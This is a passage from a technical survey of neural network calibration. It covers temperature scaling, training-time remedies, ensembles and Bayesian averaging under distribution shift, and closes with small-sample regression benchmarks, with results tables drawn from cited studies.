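Here zₖ is the logit of class k, and the sum runs over all classes. A temperature T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. If a network gives dog, wolf and fox logits of 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. With T = 2, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classes keep the same order of probability, so accuracy doesn't change.

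The analyst freezes the network's parameters and chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out cases. At that temperature, the average logit of the true class equals the average expected under the new probabilities. Suppose 100 held-out images all have the logits above, and 67 are dogs, 24 are wolves and 9 are foxes. The average logit of the true class is 0.67 × 4 + 0.24 × 2 = 3.16. The expected average is 3.70 under the original probabilities and 3.15 at T = 2, so the best temperature is about 2.

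Guo and colleagues tested the method on images and text. The table shows the ECE for some of their networks.

| Data | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| Photographs of 200 bird species | ResNet, 50 layers | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| News articles in 20 categories | Word-averaging network | 8.02% | 4.11% |
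| Reuters articles in 8 categories | Word-averaging network | 0.85% | 0.91% |

On CIFAR-100, log loss also fell, from 1.50 to 1.04. The Reuters network was already well calibrated, so there was little to correct.

Temperature scaling uses all the held-out cases to estimate one number, so a few hundred can be enough. In the example with dogs, wolves and foxes, sampling error from 100 images would typically move the top probability by less than 0.05. More flexible corrections need more data. Matrix scaling replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus a constant, which takes 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. Guo and colleagues fitted these parameters to 5,000 held-out images, and the correction raised the 110-layer network's ECE to 25.5% and its error rate from 28% to 39%. A version with a separate multiplier for each class did about as well as temperature scaling, and the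 multipliers came out nearly equal, so the network's logits were mostly too large by a common factor.

Temperature scaling is a maximum likelihood estimate, and it can fail in the same way as the estimate from three coin tosses. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that if the network makes no mistakes on the held-out cases, log loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, which pushes every confidence towards 1. A classifier with 95% accuracy has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 20 held-out cases. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or adding a small penalty. They also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits guaranteed to keep every predicted class. The statistician David Cox used the two-class version in 1958 to test whether forecasts were calibrated.

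The correction depends on the quality of the held-out labels. If 60% of people label an image "cat" and 40% "dog", a majority vote records only "cat" and loses the disagreement. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured the effect on data sets with many human judgements per example. A temperature fitted to single labels gave a worse Brier score against the spread of human answers than one fitted to that spread. The average difference was 0.003 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.079 for a language task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. The language examples were unusually ambiguous, and only the temperature fitted to the spread was fitted on examples from that set, so part of the larger difference may come from the choice of examples rather than from the labels.

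### Preventing overconfidence during training

Weight decay acts during training, and so do two common remedies that change what the network is rewarded for.

Label smoothing moves a little probability from the true class to all the classes, much as Sterzinger's method does in logistic regression. It keeps the best-fitting logits finite for the same reason. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.05, the target is 0.955 for the true class and 0.005 for each of the others.

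Focal loss keeps the ordinary labels but gives less weight to cases that the network already gets right with high confidence:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ log p

Here p is the probability of the true class, and γ is a number the user chooses. With γ = 2, a case at p = 0.9 contributes a gradient 3% as large as it would under log loss. The figure is 60% at p = 0.5 and 122% at p = 0.1. Mukhoti and colleagues found that, compared with a network trained on log loss, networks trained this way had a much smaller rise in log loss on misclassified test images and, late in training, smaller last-layer weights.

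Focal loss isn't a proper scoring rule, so minimising it can give the wrong probabilities even with unlimited data. With γ = 2, a two-class model that minimised it would give a probability of about 0.69 to an event that happens 90% of the time. Focal loss can still improve calibration in practice, because this bias towards low confidence offsets the overconfidence that comes from fitting a finite training set. How closely the two biases cancel depends on γ, the network and the data.

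Stopping training early is another option, but accuracy and calibration are usually best at different points in training. Mukhoti and colleagues found that stopping at the lowest held-out ECE improved calibration on the test set but significantly increased the error rate. *Rethinking Early Stopping* shows that the usual rule, which stops at the lowest held-out log loss, is a compromise that optimizes neither. It recommends fitting a temperature after every epoch, keeping the model from the epoch with the lowest log loss after scaling, and using that epoch's temperature for the final predictions. With two networks on three image datasets, this gave a lower test log loss than temperature scaling after the usual stopping rule. It also helped on most of 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 examples. Results on smaller tabular datasets were less clear, perhaps because choosing among many epochs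 with few held-out examples is unreliable.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, try to keep the calibration of an early epoch and the accuracy of a late one. They save a copy of the network at a point where its held-out ECE is low, such as epoch 60 of 200. They then add two penalties during the main training. The first grows as the network's probabilities for a training example move away from the saved copy's. For the second, they average the saved copy's internal features for each class, turn each example's similarity to these averages into probabilities, and penalise departures from those probabilities.

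The table gives their results for a 50-layer ResNet. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes.

| Training method | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-100 | ECE, Tiny-ImageNet | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 3.36% | 9.19% | 5.54% | 76.8% |
| Label smoothing | 3.74% | 3.96% | 3.78% | 76.8% |
| Focal loss | 1.81% | 1.77% | 1.57% | 75.9% |
| Early anchor | 0.54% | 1.28% | 1.38% | 77.7% |

Label smoothing slightly worsened calibration on CIFAR-10, where the plain network was already best calibrated. To test whether the anchor's timing mattered, Xie and colleagues also used a later copy of the network, which was more accurate but worse calibrated. With this anchor, the ECE on CIFAR-100 was 6.24%. The low ECE therefore depends on the early copy's lower confidence, not on the penalties alone.

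The method also worked for Llama3-8B, a language model that the researchers fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions. On the harder of two question sets from the same source, ECE fell from 17.2% to 3.6%, while accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.9%. The best anchor was the model before fine-tuning. This agrees with *Rethinking Early Stopping*, which reports that models that see each example only once during pretraining tend to be well calibrated, and that repeated passes over a smaller fine-tuning set tend to worsen calibration. On a first pass, a model can't yet have memorised the example it is learning from, so the training loss still penalises misplaced confidence.

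It is less clear that the anchor method is worth the extra work. Xie and colleagues do not list temperature scaling among the methods they compare. Guo and colleagues had already used it to reach an ECE of 1.26% on CIFAR-100, though with a different network and slightly different bins. Like temperature scaling, the anchor method uses held-out labels, in its case to choose the epoch.

### Newer networks and underconfidence

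In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 image models from 16 families and found no general tendency for calibration to worsen as networks became larger and more accurate, contrary to what the 2017 results had suggested. Two families without the usual convolutional layers, the vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. Their calibration advantage remained after the researchers fitted a separate temperature to each model, so it wasn't just due to a better average level of confidence.

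Within most families, larger models were still somewhat worse calibrated. One vision transformer had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%, while a smaller one had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 1.0%. But size didn't explain the differences between families, because at equal accuracy the transformers were better calibrated than the ResNets. The amount of pretraining data didn't explain them either. For one ResNet design, the ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85% with 1.3 million pretraining images, 1.82% with 12.8 million and 1.85% with 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suggest that architecture is a major factor, though the families also differed in how they were trained.

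They also asked how much these differences matter to a user who can refer uncertain cases to a person. They compared two ResNets, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate model was the better choice for this user as long as it referred no more than 70% of cases. Small differences in ECE may therefore be a poor reason to choose a less accurate model.

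Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that the newer models they tested were underconfident rather than overconfident. They compared three designs published in 2022 and 2023 (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (a ResNet, a vision transformer and the Swin Transformer) on ImageNet. ConvNeXt got 86.2% of images right but had an ECE of 9.4%, mostly because its confidence was too low. The vision transformer got 81.8% right and had an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECEs to 1.6% and 2.1%, respectively. For ConvNeXt, this means a temperature below 1, which the safeguard suggested by Mattei and Loureiro would forbid.

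On the repeat collection of ImageNet photographs described in the previous section, the ECE of the three newer, underconfident models fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points, while that of the older ones rose by 1.6 to 5.1. Shifts usually raise confidence relative to accuracy, which cancels some of the error in a model that starts out underconfident. Minderer and colleagues had seen the same effect in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only family in their study trained with label smoothing. They argue that such models are biased towards the confidence that suits a certain amount of shift, rather than better calibrated in general.

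For these models, a correction fitted on familiar images can make calibration worse. Hekler and colleagues blurred, darkened and otherwise corrupted the ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 percentage points at the fourth level and by 3.4 at the fifth, and more elaborate corrections also left EVA worse calibrated than no correction. This is probably because temperature scaling had raised EVA's confidence to suit clean images, and that confidence was no longer justified on badly corrupted ones. The ResNet and the vision transformer, which started out overconfident, still benefited from correction on two sets of new photographs. Whether temperature scaling helps after a shift therefore depends partly on whether it had raised or lowered the model's confidence.

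The newer models lost their advantage under shift when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of the designs on medical images. On corrupted photographs of skin lesions, calibration worsened along with accuracy for all four, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from training, especially pretraining on huge numbers of similar images, rather than from the architecture. They did not investigate what caused the underconfidence, but list architecture, pretraining data and heavy regularisation as possible reasons.

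### Training choices and parameter uncertainty

The best evidence about what causes miscalibration comes from experiments that change one training choice and keep the network and data the same. These experiments show that weight decay, the loss function and the length of training all affect calibration. Comparisons between model families are weaker evidence because the families differ in several ways at once.

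None of these experiments shows that ignoring parameter uncertainty causes the overconfidence. Every network in the main comparisons predicts from a single setting of its parameters. ConvNeXt uses a point estimate and is underconfident, so using a point estimate isn't enough to make a network overconfident. Averaging over parameters also isn't necessary for a low ECE on familiar data, since temperature scaling achieves one with a single setting.

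However, the success of temperature scaling doesn't rule out parameter uncertainty as a cause, because a correction can work without addressing the source of the error. In the logistic regressions above, the overconfidence provably came from having too few observations per variable, yet dividing the logits by one number still roughly calibrated the predictions. To separate the explanations, experiments would need to keep the network and loss function fixed and vary either the number of training examples or whether the predictions average over several parameter settings.

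## Experiments on test data that differ from the training data

Temperature scaling and averaging over several networks can both give a low expected calibration error (ECE) on test images similar to the training images, so the difference between the two methods shows mainly on shifted data. Ovadia and colleagues compared them under distribution shift in 2019, and researchers still compare new results with theirs.

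### Sixteen kinds of damage

Ovadia and colleagues trained residual networks on clean photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested the networks on corrupted versions of the test images. They used 16 kinds of corruption, including blur and noise, at five strengths each, which gave 80 corrupted test sets per dataset. The labels stayed the same, so this is covariate shift as long as the object remains recognisable.

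The table gives the ECE for four methods. The temperature comes from clean held-out images. Dropout sampling, explained below, averages over random variations of one network. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the damaged test sets exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
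| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout sampling | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling was better than no correction, but its benefit shrank as the damage grew. On CIFAR-10 it cut the median ECE by more than half, but the upper-quartile ECE was still 18%. The ensemble remained the best calibrated on both collections. It was also the most accurate method on damaged images, which partly explains its lower ECE, because higher accuracy reduces overconfidence even if confidence stays the same.

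Most of the gain came from the first five networks, though ensembles of up to 50 did slightly better. Ovadia and colleagues also trained single networks with twice as many filters to check whether size alone explained the gain. These were no more accurate and no better calibrated under medium or heavy damage.

Results were less consistent on other kinds of data. In a test with 37 million records of online advertisements, the researchers simulated shift by replacing categories with random ones. Calibration was then worse with temperature scaling than without it (a median ECE of 11.3% against 9.7%). The ensemble's ECE was 10.0%, no better than a single network's, although its Brier score was better (0.366 against 0.385).

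Variational inference, which approximates the posterior by giving each weight its own normal distribution, performed best on rotated and shifted handwritten digits. It had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but the best Brier score under heavy shift. Ovadia and colleagues could not get it to work well on larger tasks.

An ensemble can outperform other methods and still be overconfident. In one test, classifiers were trained on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then tested on sequences from those classes and 60 others. The ensemble did best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

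### How averaging lowers confidence

Dropout sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each training step. Engineers normally switch it off after training. In dropout sampling, they leave it on, run the same input through the network many times (128 in the photograph tests), and average the probabilities. Each run drops different values, so the probabilities vary somewhat.

The networks in a deep ensemble differ because each starts from different random weights and sees the same training examples in a different order. An ensemble of ten networks needs ten training runs and ten times the storage of one network, whereas dropout sampling stores one network and needs extra computation only when making predictions.

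Suppose three networks classify a blurred photograph as a dog or a cat, and they give "dog" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10. Each network is at least 90% confident in its own answer, but the ensemble, which averages their probabilities, gives "dog" only 0.65. If all three had ranked "dog" first, the ensemble's confidence would have been the average of theirs. Averaging therefore does little to reduce overconfidence when all the networks are confident in the same wrong answer.

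Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, write this as an exact sum. If the uncertainty of a prediction is 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the probability of class k, then

ensemble uncertainty = disagreement + average uncertainty of the members

Disagreement here is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. In the example, it accounts for 0.303 of the ensemble's total uncertainty of 0.455, or two thirds, and the other term is 0.152. The ensemble's Brier score is better than its members' average score by the same 0.303, whichever animal the photograph shows.

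Random starts matter because they lead to networks that behave differently. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) found that networks trained from separate starts reached entirely different solutions, while networks taken from a single training run made similar predictions even when their weights were far apart. This may be why methods that explore the area around one solution, such as the Laplace approximation, tend to produce predictions that disagree less.

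### Several networks or one larger one

Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement among an ensemble's members can help detect shift in a way that no single network can. In 13 ensembles of five networks each, members disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones. But when the researchers compared familiar and shifted images on which the individual members were equally unsure, the amount of disagreement was almost the same, so it added little information about shift beyond the members' own probabilities.

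An ensemble of four networks and one wider network that performed equally well both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.210 on a newer set of similar photographs. Both improved on a small single network for largely the same images (the correlation was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer set). Across a much larger collection of models, performance on familiar images predicted performance on shifted ones, and ensembles followed the same trend as single networks. This was true for accuracy, log loss, Brier score and a squared version of the calibration error. It could not be tested with ECE, because a network's ECE on familiar images was a poor predictor of its ECE on shifted ones.

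This result need not conflict with that of Ovadia and colleagues, because the two experiments tested different things. Ovadia and colleagues doubled a network's filters to see whether the extra capacity was enough to match an ensemble, and it was not. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble with a larger network that already matched it. They concede that such a network isn't always easy to train, so an ensemble can still be the practical choice.

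*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe and Buchanan, 2023) studied nearly 600 ensembles and found that encouraging members to disagree helped ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. In a further set of more than 1,000 ensembles, using higher-capacity members helped far more than mixing different designs, even though the higher-capacity members often disagreed less.

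Ensembles remain a strong choice among approximate Bayesian methods. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) tested many of these methods on realistic distribution shifts. With convolutional networks, ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated by a wide margin than approximations built around a single solution. This held even when all members started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random initialization of their last layers.

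Averaging several networks usually improves on each of them. The experiments of Abe and colleagues cast doubt on whether the improvement comes from measuring parameter uncertainty, since a single better network can have the same effect.

### Real shifts and the order of corrections

Damaged photographs are convenient but artificial test data. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021), in *Shifts*, used weather records instead. They trained models on tropical, dry and mild climates and tested them on snowy and polar ones later in the year. A single model's accuracy at predicting the type of precipitation fell from 66.7% in the familiar climates to 44.5% in the new ones. An ensemble of ten models scored 68.2% and 46.7%. Its gain of about two points was small compared with the drop of more than 20 points between the familiar and new climates.

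Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence on calibration in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, with shifts such as new mammography scanners, different stains for tissue samples and wildlife cameras in new places. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated under shift than their members, whichever correction the researchers used. Models that started from large pretrained networks were also better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles of them gave the best results overall.

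Fitting a temperature to each ensemble member before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data, while fitting one temperature to the finished ensemble often gave better calibration on data similar to the training data.

One possible reason is that averaging calibrated networks can produce an underconfident ensemble. Suppose dogs make up half of all images, and two calibrated networks each give "dog" a probability of 0.8 based on independent clues. Each clue multiplies the odds by 4, so the correct odds are 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94, but the average is still 0.8. This underconfidence then offsets the overconfidence caused by shift, much as it did for the vision models of Hekler and colleagues. A temperature fitted after averaging corrects the underconfidence in advance, so it can no longer offset the effect of shift.

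Roschewitz and colleagues improved the calibration of single networks under shift by adding photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the images used for fitting the temperature. About one texture for every ten ordinary images was enough to match or beat a more complicated method designed for that purpose. On several tasks, adding textures made calibration on familiar images worse. It often harmed the calibration of ensembles on both familiar and shifted images, perhaps because they needed no further reduction in confidence.

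### Satellite images under cloud

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Beyond Accuracy*. They kept the weights of 16 image encoders fixed, most of them large pretrained networks, and trained a small linear classifier on top of each for four satellite and aerial image tasks. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five strengths.

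The classifiers averaged 84% accuracy on clean images, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 4%. Accuracy fell to 34% under the third strength of cloud and to 15% under the heaviest, while confidence fell much less. At the third strength, ECE averaged 40.0% for the eight encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 24.1% for those pretrained on everyday photographs.

Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, barely changed the average ECE of these eight encoders, which went from 40.0% to 40.3%. Some individual encoders changed more, with the ECE falling by 6.6 percentage points for one and rising by 4.3 for another. This would be expected if the temperatures fitted on clean images lowered confidence in some classifiers and raised it in others.

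With one encoder, averaging five classifiers reduced the ECE by 9 points at the third strength and 18 at the fifth. With another, it reduced the ECE slightly at the third strength but increased it at the fifth. This was a weak version of a deep ensemble because all five classifiers used the same frozen features. Penalised logistic regression has only one best set of weights, so such classifiers end up nearly the same wherever training starts. The researchers also trained the five with a different optimiser from the single classifier, which may account for some of the change.

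A Gaussian process output layer had a larger effect, roughly halving the signed confidence gap under heavy cloud with about the same accuracy. But it raised the expected calibration error on clean images from about 3.6% to 10.8%, so some of the improvement may come from lower confidence on all images.

Users can sometimes tolerate poor calibration if the model is less confident when it is wrong, because they can send the doubtful cases to a person. Here, setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank towards zero as the images became more damaged. Users also could not have picked a safe encoder in advance, because the ranking by ECE on clean images was almost unrelated to the ranking under cloud.

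Lehmann and colleagues suggest that satellite-pretrained encoders were more overconfident because their features changed less when the images changed, so the classifier's confidence stayed high. However, one encoder had stable features and little overconfidence, and the researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis.

### How noise turns into confidence

Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, explains more exactly why a temperature fitted to old data fails. Graph neural networks classify linked items, such as accounts in a payment system, by combining each item's features with those of its neighbours. Bahi analysed a simple version with two classes, in which the logits follow a bell curve.

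Let the logits have mean m for one class and −m for the other, with variance s² in both. If the classes are equally common, the true log odds for an item with logit t are the logarithm of the ratio of the two bell curves at t:

((t + m)² − (t − m)²) ÷ 2s² = (2m/s²) × t

The model uses t as the log odds, so it is calibrated only if κ = 2m/s² equals 1. It is overconfident when κ is below 1 and underconfident when κ is above 1. The best temperature is 1/κ.

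If m = 2 and s² = 4, then κ = 1, and the model's accuracy and average confidence are both 84%. If noisier inputs double the variance to 8, accuracy drops to 76%, but average confidence rises slightly, to 86%, because noise also produces large logits and the model converts them to high confidence just as it does logits produced by evidence. A logit of 3 still gives a confidence of 95%, although such answers are now right only 82% of the time.

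In this model, extra noise in the features can only cause overconfidence, because it raises s² and does not change m. A change in the links can cause either overconfidence or underconfidence. With features of moderate quality, if 80% of links join items of the same class in the training data but only 65% do in the test data, κ falls to about 0.43. If the share rises to 90% instead, κ is about 1.6 and the model becomes underconfident.

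Temperature scaling can remove this error completely by dividing by 1/κ. But the old data give κ for the old distribution, and collecting more of them only makes the estimate of that wrong value more precise. Bahi added noise to five real graphs and found that one temperature, chosen with labels from the noisy data, reduced the ECE to between 0.7% and 2.4% on all of them. A temperature chosen from the original data left the ECE as high as 20.6%.

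Bahi also tried to choose the temperature without new labels by estimating the model's accuracy from its outputs. On a graph of Amazon products, the estimated accuracy was 81% when the true accuracy was 38%, and the correction raised the ECE from 8.5% to 43.2%. The analysis assumes that the shift affects every item equally. If it doesn't, no single temperature is right for all of them.

### A more accurate Bayesian average

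Ensembles and dropout sampling are at best rough approximations to Bayesian averaging. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found that a more accurate average can do much worse under shift. This counts against the explanation that ensembles and dropout sampling help under shift because they account for parameter uncertainty, since a more accurate average should then help more.

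They drew parameter settings from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method treats the parameters as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape that is low where the posterior probability is high. The particle gets repeated random pushes, and over a long run it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Averaging the predictions from the recorded positions approximates the Bayesian integral far more closely than an ensemble does. The method also takes a lot of computation, and even for small networks, a run took several hours on eight data-centre processors.

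With a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian average beat the MAP estimate by more than 5 percentage points of accuracy on clean test images. But on heavily pixelated copies of those images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the MAP estimate.

Smaller networks showed the same pattern. When Izmailov and colleagues added fog to handwritten digits or changed their brightness, one version of the Bayesian average did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten MAP estimates stayed above 90% accuracy. Averaging lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits by nearly 20 points when it was tested on photographed house numbers. On CIFAR-10, the average did worse than a single MAP estimate for every type of added noise.

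The average was still competitive when the digits were rotated, stretched or moved. On STL-10, another photograph collection that shares nine classes with CIFAR-10, it beat the MAP estimate but not the ensemble. Any explanation of its losses therefore has to account for noise and fog doing so much more harm than rotation.

### The dead-pixel lemma

Handwritten digits in MNIST sit in the middle of the image. Many pixels near the edge are black (value 0) in every training example. Izmailov and colleagues call these dead pixels.

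A unit in the first layer of a fully connected network computes

ReLU( Σ xᵢwᵢ + b )

where xᵢ is the value of pixel i, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. If pixel k is dead, xₖwₖ is 0 for every training image, whatever the value of wₖ. The likelihood therefore doesn't depend on wₖ. If the prior treats wₖ as independent of the other parameters, Bayes' rule gives

p(wₖ, others | D) ∝ p(wₖ) × p(others) × p(D | others)

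The weight wₖ appears only in the first factor, which is its prior. Its posterior therefore equals its prior, as the lemma states, and adding training images in which pixel k is black doesn't change this. The MAP estimate of wₖ is the peak of this posterior, which is 0 for the usual Gaussian prior.

The difference is harmless as long as the pixel stays black. Suppose that noise then gives 100 dead pixels a value of 0.5 each, and that the prior on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.2. Under the MAP estimate all 100 weights are 0, so the first layer ignores the noise. In a setting drawn from the posterior, the weights are random, and together they add a random number to the unit's sum, with standard deviation

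√(100 × 0.5² × 0.2²) = 1

This number is zero on average, but its effects do not cancel out when many settings are averaged, because a ReLU cuts off negative sums and keeps positive ones. In a linear model they would cancel. Suppose that the rest of the image gives the unit a sum of −1, so that it should be off. The random number switches the unit on in about 16% of the settings, and its average output is 0.08 instead of 0. Hundreds of units in the layer receive such random numbers, and their outputs feed into the later layers.

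The last-layer Laplace approximation avoids this loss of accuracy in two-class problems because the logit is linear in the uncertain weights. Izmailov and colleagues treated the weights in every layer as uncertain in their experiments.

### Pixels that vary together

Preprocessing could remove pixels that never change, and photographs rarely have any. But a more general form of the lemma covers any linear combination of the inputs that stays constant in the training data.

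Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value. Their contribution to a unit's sum can be written as

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂)/2 + (w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂)/2

The last term is zero for every training image, so the data determine w₁ + w₂ but give no information about w₁ − w₂. If the weights have independent Gaussian priors of equal width, the posterior distribution of their difference is the same as the prior. If the weights must add up to 1 to fit the data, the MAP estimate is 0.5 for both, while samples from the posterior might be 0.9 and 0.1, or −0.2 and 1.2. All three pairs give the same predictions on the training images. If noise later makes the first pixel 1 and the second 0, the two pixels together contribute 0.5, 0.9 and −0.2 under the three pairs, respectively.

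In real photographs, neighbouring pixels are nearly equal but not identical, so the data provide only a little information about the difference. Noise changes each pixel separately and breaks this pattern. Rotating or moving an image mostly preserves it, which fits the results.

Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so a dead pixel at the edge has no weight of its own. They still have a form of the same weakness, but it depends on whether some combination of pixels stays constant across all the small patches of the training images.

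Izmailov and colleagues tested the explanation by adding noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the images vary most and, separately, along the 50 in which they vary least. Noise along the most variable directions affected the Bayesian average and the MAP estimate about equally, but noise along the least variable ones hurt the Bayesian average and barely affected the MAP estimate. As the theory predicts, the sampled weights along directions with little variation followed the prior, while the MAP weights were close to zero.

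### Why rougher methods escape

A deep ensemble averages several MAP estimates, each with weights near zero on dead pixels, so it also ignores noise there. Dropout sampling modifies MAP training and gives similar protection. These methods do well under such shifts partly because they approximate the posterior poorly.

Weight decay provides the protection. A dead pixel has no effect on its weight during training, so only the weight decay penalty pulls that weight towards zero. Without the penalty, the weight stays at its random starting value, and the network responds to noise much as a network drawn at random from the prior would.

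Abe and colleagues found that ensemble members disagree no more on shifted images than on familiar ones when the members' own uncertainty is the same. An exact Bayesian calculation in the same paper did show extra disagreement, so they conclude that ensemble members should not be treated as draws from the true posterior. The lack of extra disagreement may not be a defect, because the randomness that produces it in a Bayesian model also sharply reduced accuracy in the experiments with noisy images.

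All the comparisons above between the Bayesian average and the MAP estimate concern accuracy, which alone does not show whether a model is overconfident. A model that is right 44% of the time is not overconfident if its average confidence is also 44%. The random weights differ between posterior draws, so the draws should often disagree about a noisy image, which lowers the averaged confidence. The Bayesian average could therefore be less overconfident than the MAP estimate on images where it makes many more mistakes. In the digit tests of Ovadia and colleagues, variational inference similarly had lower accuracy on ordinary digits but the best Brier score under heavy shift.

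The MAP estimate gives edge pixels zero weight because the prior peaks at zero, not because the training data showed that they are irrelevant. Zero weight is the right choice when the pixels light up through noise. If they carried real information, such as a warning mark in the corner of a scan, the same network would ignore it, and its predictions would be just as confident.

### Choosing a better prior

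Since the data cannot determine these weights, the remedy has to come from the prior. Izmailov and colleagues tried priors with heavier tails and also a sharpened posterior, which concentrates on the best-fitting settings. Neither solved the problem. They then designed a prior for the first layer that uses the training inputs:

w ~ N(0, αΣ + εI)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. The prior is wide in directions where the inputs vary a lot, and has only the variance ε in directions where they don't vary, because the αΣ part is zero there. If ε is 0.0001, each weight on a dead pixel has a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.2, and the standard deviation of the random number in the example above falls from 1 to 0.05. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

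With this prior, the Bayesian average improved under nearly all the shifts for a fully connected network on handwritten digits and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The largest gains were on noisy images and new image collections, where the average became competitive with deep ensembles. It still did worse than the MAP estimate on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. For a convolutional network on handwritten digits, the new prior made little difference by itself, and Izmailov and colleagues had to add a second prior that limits the sum of the weights.

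Using the new prior means assuming that directions in which the training data don't vary will not matter later. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) also considers an input feature that hardly varies during training, but treats the undetermined weight as a reason for doubt. It uses a prior that depends on the new input, so that uncertainty grows for inputs far from the training data. The paper reports better accuracy and calibration than existing methods on real and simulated shifts.

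Which assumption is better depends on what the change means. If there is dust on a lens, ignoring the new signal keeps the model accurate. But if a blood marker that was normal in every training patient is high in a new patient, a doctor would want the model to become less sure. The training inputs look the same in both cases, so someone who knows where the data came from has to choose the assumption.

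The problem can occur even with undamaged test images from the same source as the training data. Fifty training images of 784 pixels each have no variation in at least 735 independent directions, and a new image from the same source will usually differ from them in some of those directions. Izmailov and colleagues found that Bayesian averaging can also do worse than the MAP estimate when the training set is very small.

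## Experiments with few training examples

Bai and colleagues proved that a logistic regression's overconfidence depends on the number of variables per observation. For neural networks, researchers rely on experiments, in which they train the same network on samples of different sizes and compare point estimates with averages over several parameter settings. Most benchmarks of these methods use thousands of training examples, so they are a poor guide for someone who has 50.

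### Six methods on 30 to 500 examples

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, trained small networks to predict numbers. They used one synthetic dataset and four real ones, on the energy needs of buildings, the strength of concrete, the motion of a robot arm and the drag on yacht hulls. Training sets ranged from 30 to 500 examples, though the energy data allowed at most 200 and the yacht data at most 100. At each size they drew 50 fresh training sets, trained every method on each one and scored it on a fixed test set.

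The network predicted a value and a variance for each case. The six methods were a MAP estimate with very weak weight decay, dropout sampling, deep ensembles, variational inference, conformal prediction, and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to snapshots of the weights from one training run.

The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole predicted distribution with the value that turned up:

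CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − H(z))² dz

Here F(z) is the predicted probability that the value is at most z, and H(z) is 0 below the observed value and 1 from there upwards. Lower scores are better. If a model predicts a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the observed value is 2, the CRPS is 1.45. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the CRPS would be 1.99, because the CRPS of a very narrow forecast is close to its absolute error. Log loss would rise from 2.9 to about 20,000. CRPS therefore penalizes overconfidence much less than log loss does, but it also varies much less from one small sample to the next.

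The table gives average results on the synthetic data. The coverage figures are for intervals that should contain 90% of the test values.

| Method | CRPS, 50 examples | CRPS, 500 examples | Coverage, 50 examples | Coverage, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 0.277 | 0.216 | 0% | 4% |
| Dropout sampling | 0.192 | 0.149 | 69% | 84% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.206 | 0.170 | 58% | 56% |
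| Variational inference | 0.202 | 0.162 | 57% | 77% |
| Conformal prediction | 0.240 | 0.185 | 93% | 87% |
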